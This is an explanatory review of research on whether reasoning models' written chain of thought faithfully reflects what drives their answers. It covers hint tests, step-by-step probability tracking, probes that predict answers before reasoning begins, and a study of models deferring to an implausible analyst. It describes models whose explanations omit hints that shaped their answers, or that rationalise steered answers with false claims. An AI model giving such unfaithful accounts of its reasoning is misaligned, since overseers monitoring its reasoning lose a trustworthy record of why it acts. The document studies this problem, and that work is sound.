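Newer reasoning models have more room to mention a hint in their working text. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether they do in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Tapwal and colleagues summarise the result by saying that disclosure was low even when hints had clearly influenced the answers. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports that models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often fail to mention misleading hints that affected them. Chen and colleagues also found that models disclosed a direct suggestion more often than a hint hidden in the question's metadata.

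Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, combined the hint test with a measure of influence. They added a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or put that option in a metadata field. They then stopped the model after each step of its reasoning and measured the probability of its eventual answer:

cᵢ = P(final answer | question, first i steps)

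If c is high before the first step and stays high, the reasoning had little effect on the answer. If c starts low and rises, the reasoning probably led the model to the answer.

On questions without hints, mostly about common sense and analysis, "distilled" models (smaller models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning) changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65 percent of cases. Ordinary chat models did so in 25 percent of cases and full reasoning models in 24 percent. When full reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than chat models to correct a mistake.

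The hinted questions show that influence and faithfulness can come apart. In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer rose during explanations that never mentioned the hint. In QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, the hinted answer was likely from the start and stayed so, even when the explanation openly credited the hint. There are four possible combinations:

| | Explanation names the main cause | Explanation leaves it out |
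|---|---|---|
| **Affects the answer** | A model calculates 24% of 30% in writing and answers 7.2% | A distilled model argues its way to the professor's option without mentioning the professor |
| **Does not affect the answer** | QwQ-32B credits the hint, but already favoured the hinted option before writing | A reasoning model already favours the hinted option and defends it on other grounds |

The evidence for influence is weaker than these examples suggest. In the distilled models, the probability often jumped at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this to mean that the model needed the whole explanation. But if the last step states the answer, the model may just be repeating it, as in Garcia's experiments.

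It is also risky to call an explanation unfaithful because the answer is the same without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers mostly stayed the same when the model had a strong initial belief, but that unfaithful explanations were more common when its belief was weak.

### How a hint can act through an explanation that omits it

The formula for explain-first answers shows how an explanation can carry the influence of a hint it never mentions. Let h be the hint, x the question, r an explanation and y the hinted answer. The total effect of the hint on the probability of y is the sum of two parts:

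through the explanation = Σᵣ [P(r | x, h) − P(r | x)] · P(y | x, r)

directly = Σᵣ P(r | x, h) · [P(y | x, h, r) − P(y | x, r)]

In the first part, the hint changes which explanation the model writes. In the second, it changes the answer the model gives after a particular explanation.

Here is a version of the oil-spill question with invented numbers. The model argues either that nutrients fall or that they rise, and B is the hinted answer.

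| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that nutrients rise | 20% | 70% |
| Chooses B after writing that they rise | 90% | 95% |
| Chooses B after writing that they fall | 10% | 30% |

Without the hint, the probability of B is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. With it, the probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.755. To separate the two parts, an experimenter could let the model write its explanation with the hint present, remove the hint, and then ask for the answer. The probability of B would then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

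So 40 of the 49.5 points come through the explanation, and 9.5 come directly from the hint. The statement that nutrients rise does make the model choose B, but a reader would never learn why the model made it. Zhang's picture swap used the same approach.

### Predicting the answer before the explanation

Researchers can also look for the answer in a model's internal activity before it writes anything. They train a simple classifier like Zhang's, called a probe, and test whether it can predict the model's later answers to new questions. The probe's score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

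*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* did this with five small models and four sets of two-option questions. The probes scored above 0.98 on whether a sentence contained an anachronism and above 0.99 on whether a social action was acceptable. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most on average across the five models, though only slightly more than on questions about sport.

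Predicting a model's answer does not prove that the model has already settled on it. We can predict that a pupil will write 7.2 percent even if she still needs to do the sum. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's score on anachronisms rounded to 1.000, yet the prompt with reasoning raised accuracy from 75.2 to 87.0 percent. The model may have needed its written reasoning even though the result was predictable. Or the gain may have come from the worked explanations in the prompt, as some of the gain did in Ye and Durrett's puzzles.

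The study also took correct answers and either replaced their explanations with dots or changed them to support the wrong option. Dots changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without the explanation. But on the anachronisms task, misleading explanations changed more than half of the answers in all five models.

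The researchers also altered the models' internal activity in the direction they had found with the probe, which often reversed the answer. In one example about sport, the altered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, a model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Altering the activity in random directions reversed fewer answers, so the direction found with the probe was relevant to the answer. But the researchers kept altering the activity while the model wrote its explanation and answer, so the reversals don't show that the state before the explanation determined the answer.

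Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict when a hint would change a model's answer. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and kept only explanations that did not mention the hint. Before the model had written anything, the probes distinguished cases where it would switch to the hinted option from all other cases with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. These scores are well above chance but far from perfect, and the probes may partly be detecting questions on which the model's answer is uncertain and easily changed.

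Researchers also tested whether a probe could identify the hinted option while the model was reasoning. On one set of questions, with an expert's suggestion as the hint, the probe's accuracy on Qwen3-8B was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25 percent) in the middle, and rose to 95 percent near the end. The hint seems to become important again as the model approaches its answer, although the written reasoning never mentions it.

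Larger models show a similar difference between tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, a probe could often identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before another model could tell from the text. On difficult science questions, the probe started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, it improved at about the same rate as the model reading the text, while for GPT-OSS the two rates matched less closely. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

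A single explanation can contain some text that influences the answer and some that doesn't. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models typically settled on an answer after a single important step. They often went on to express doubts and check their work, but the probability of the answer barely changed. Someone who tested only these later steps would conclude that the explanation had no influence, even though testing the important step would show that it did.

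### A suspicious statistic in a group chat

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models saw a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One analyst sometimes gave an impossibly precise estimate, such as claiming that a survey of 2,400 accounts put the true value between 74.97 and 75.03 percent, when a realistic range would be about 73.3 to 76.7 percent.

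When the models reviewed this kind of claim by itself, they nearly always identified the problem. In the group chat, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the range in only 15 percent of its reasoning, and in 65 percent of those cases it still endorsed the analyst. The researchers measured the analyst's influence on the model's estimate as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

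This measure is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst. In one case, the other sources averaged about 82 percent and the analyst claimed 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the range suspicious but settled on 52 to 55 percent. Using the midpoint of its answer, 53.5, gives (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) ≈ 0.86. The model identified a good reason for doubt but still gave the analyst most of the weight.

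In another case, Opus wrote that it trusted the analyst because the method was the most rigorous. This seems largely correct about the cause, because adding a plausible description of the method greatly increased the analyst's influence across the experiment. But the effect probably didn't require written reasoning. Compared with a bare claim, a description of the method with valid statistics increased the analyst's influence on Opus by 0.50 with thinking on and 0.48 with it off. In Qwen3 32B, the increase was 0.24 with thinking on and 0.11 with it off, so thinking may have strengthened the effect there, though the weakness was present either way.
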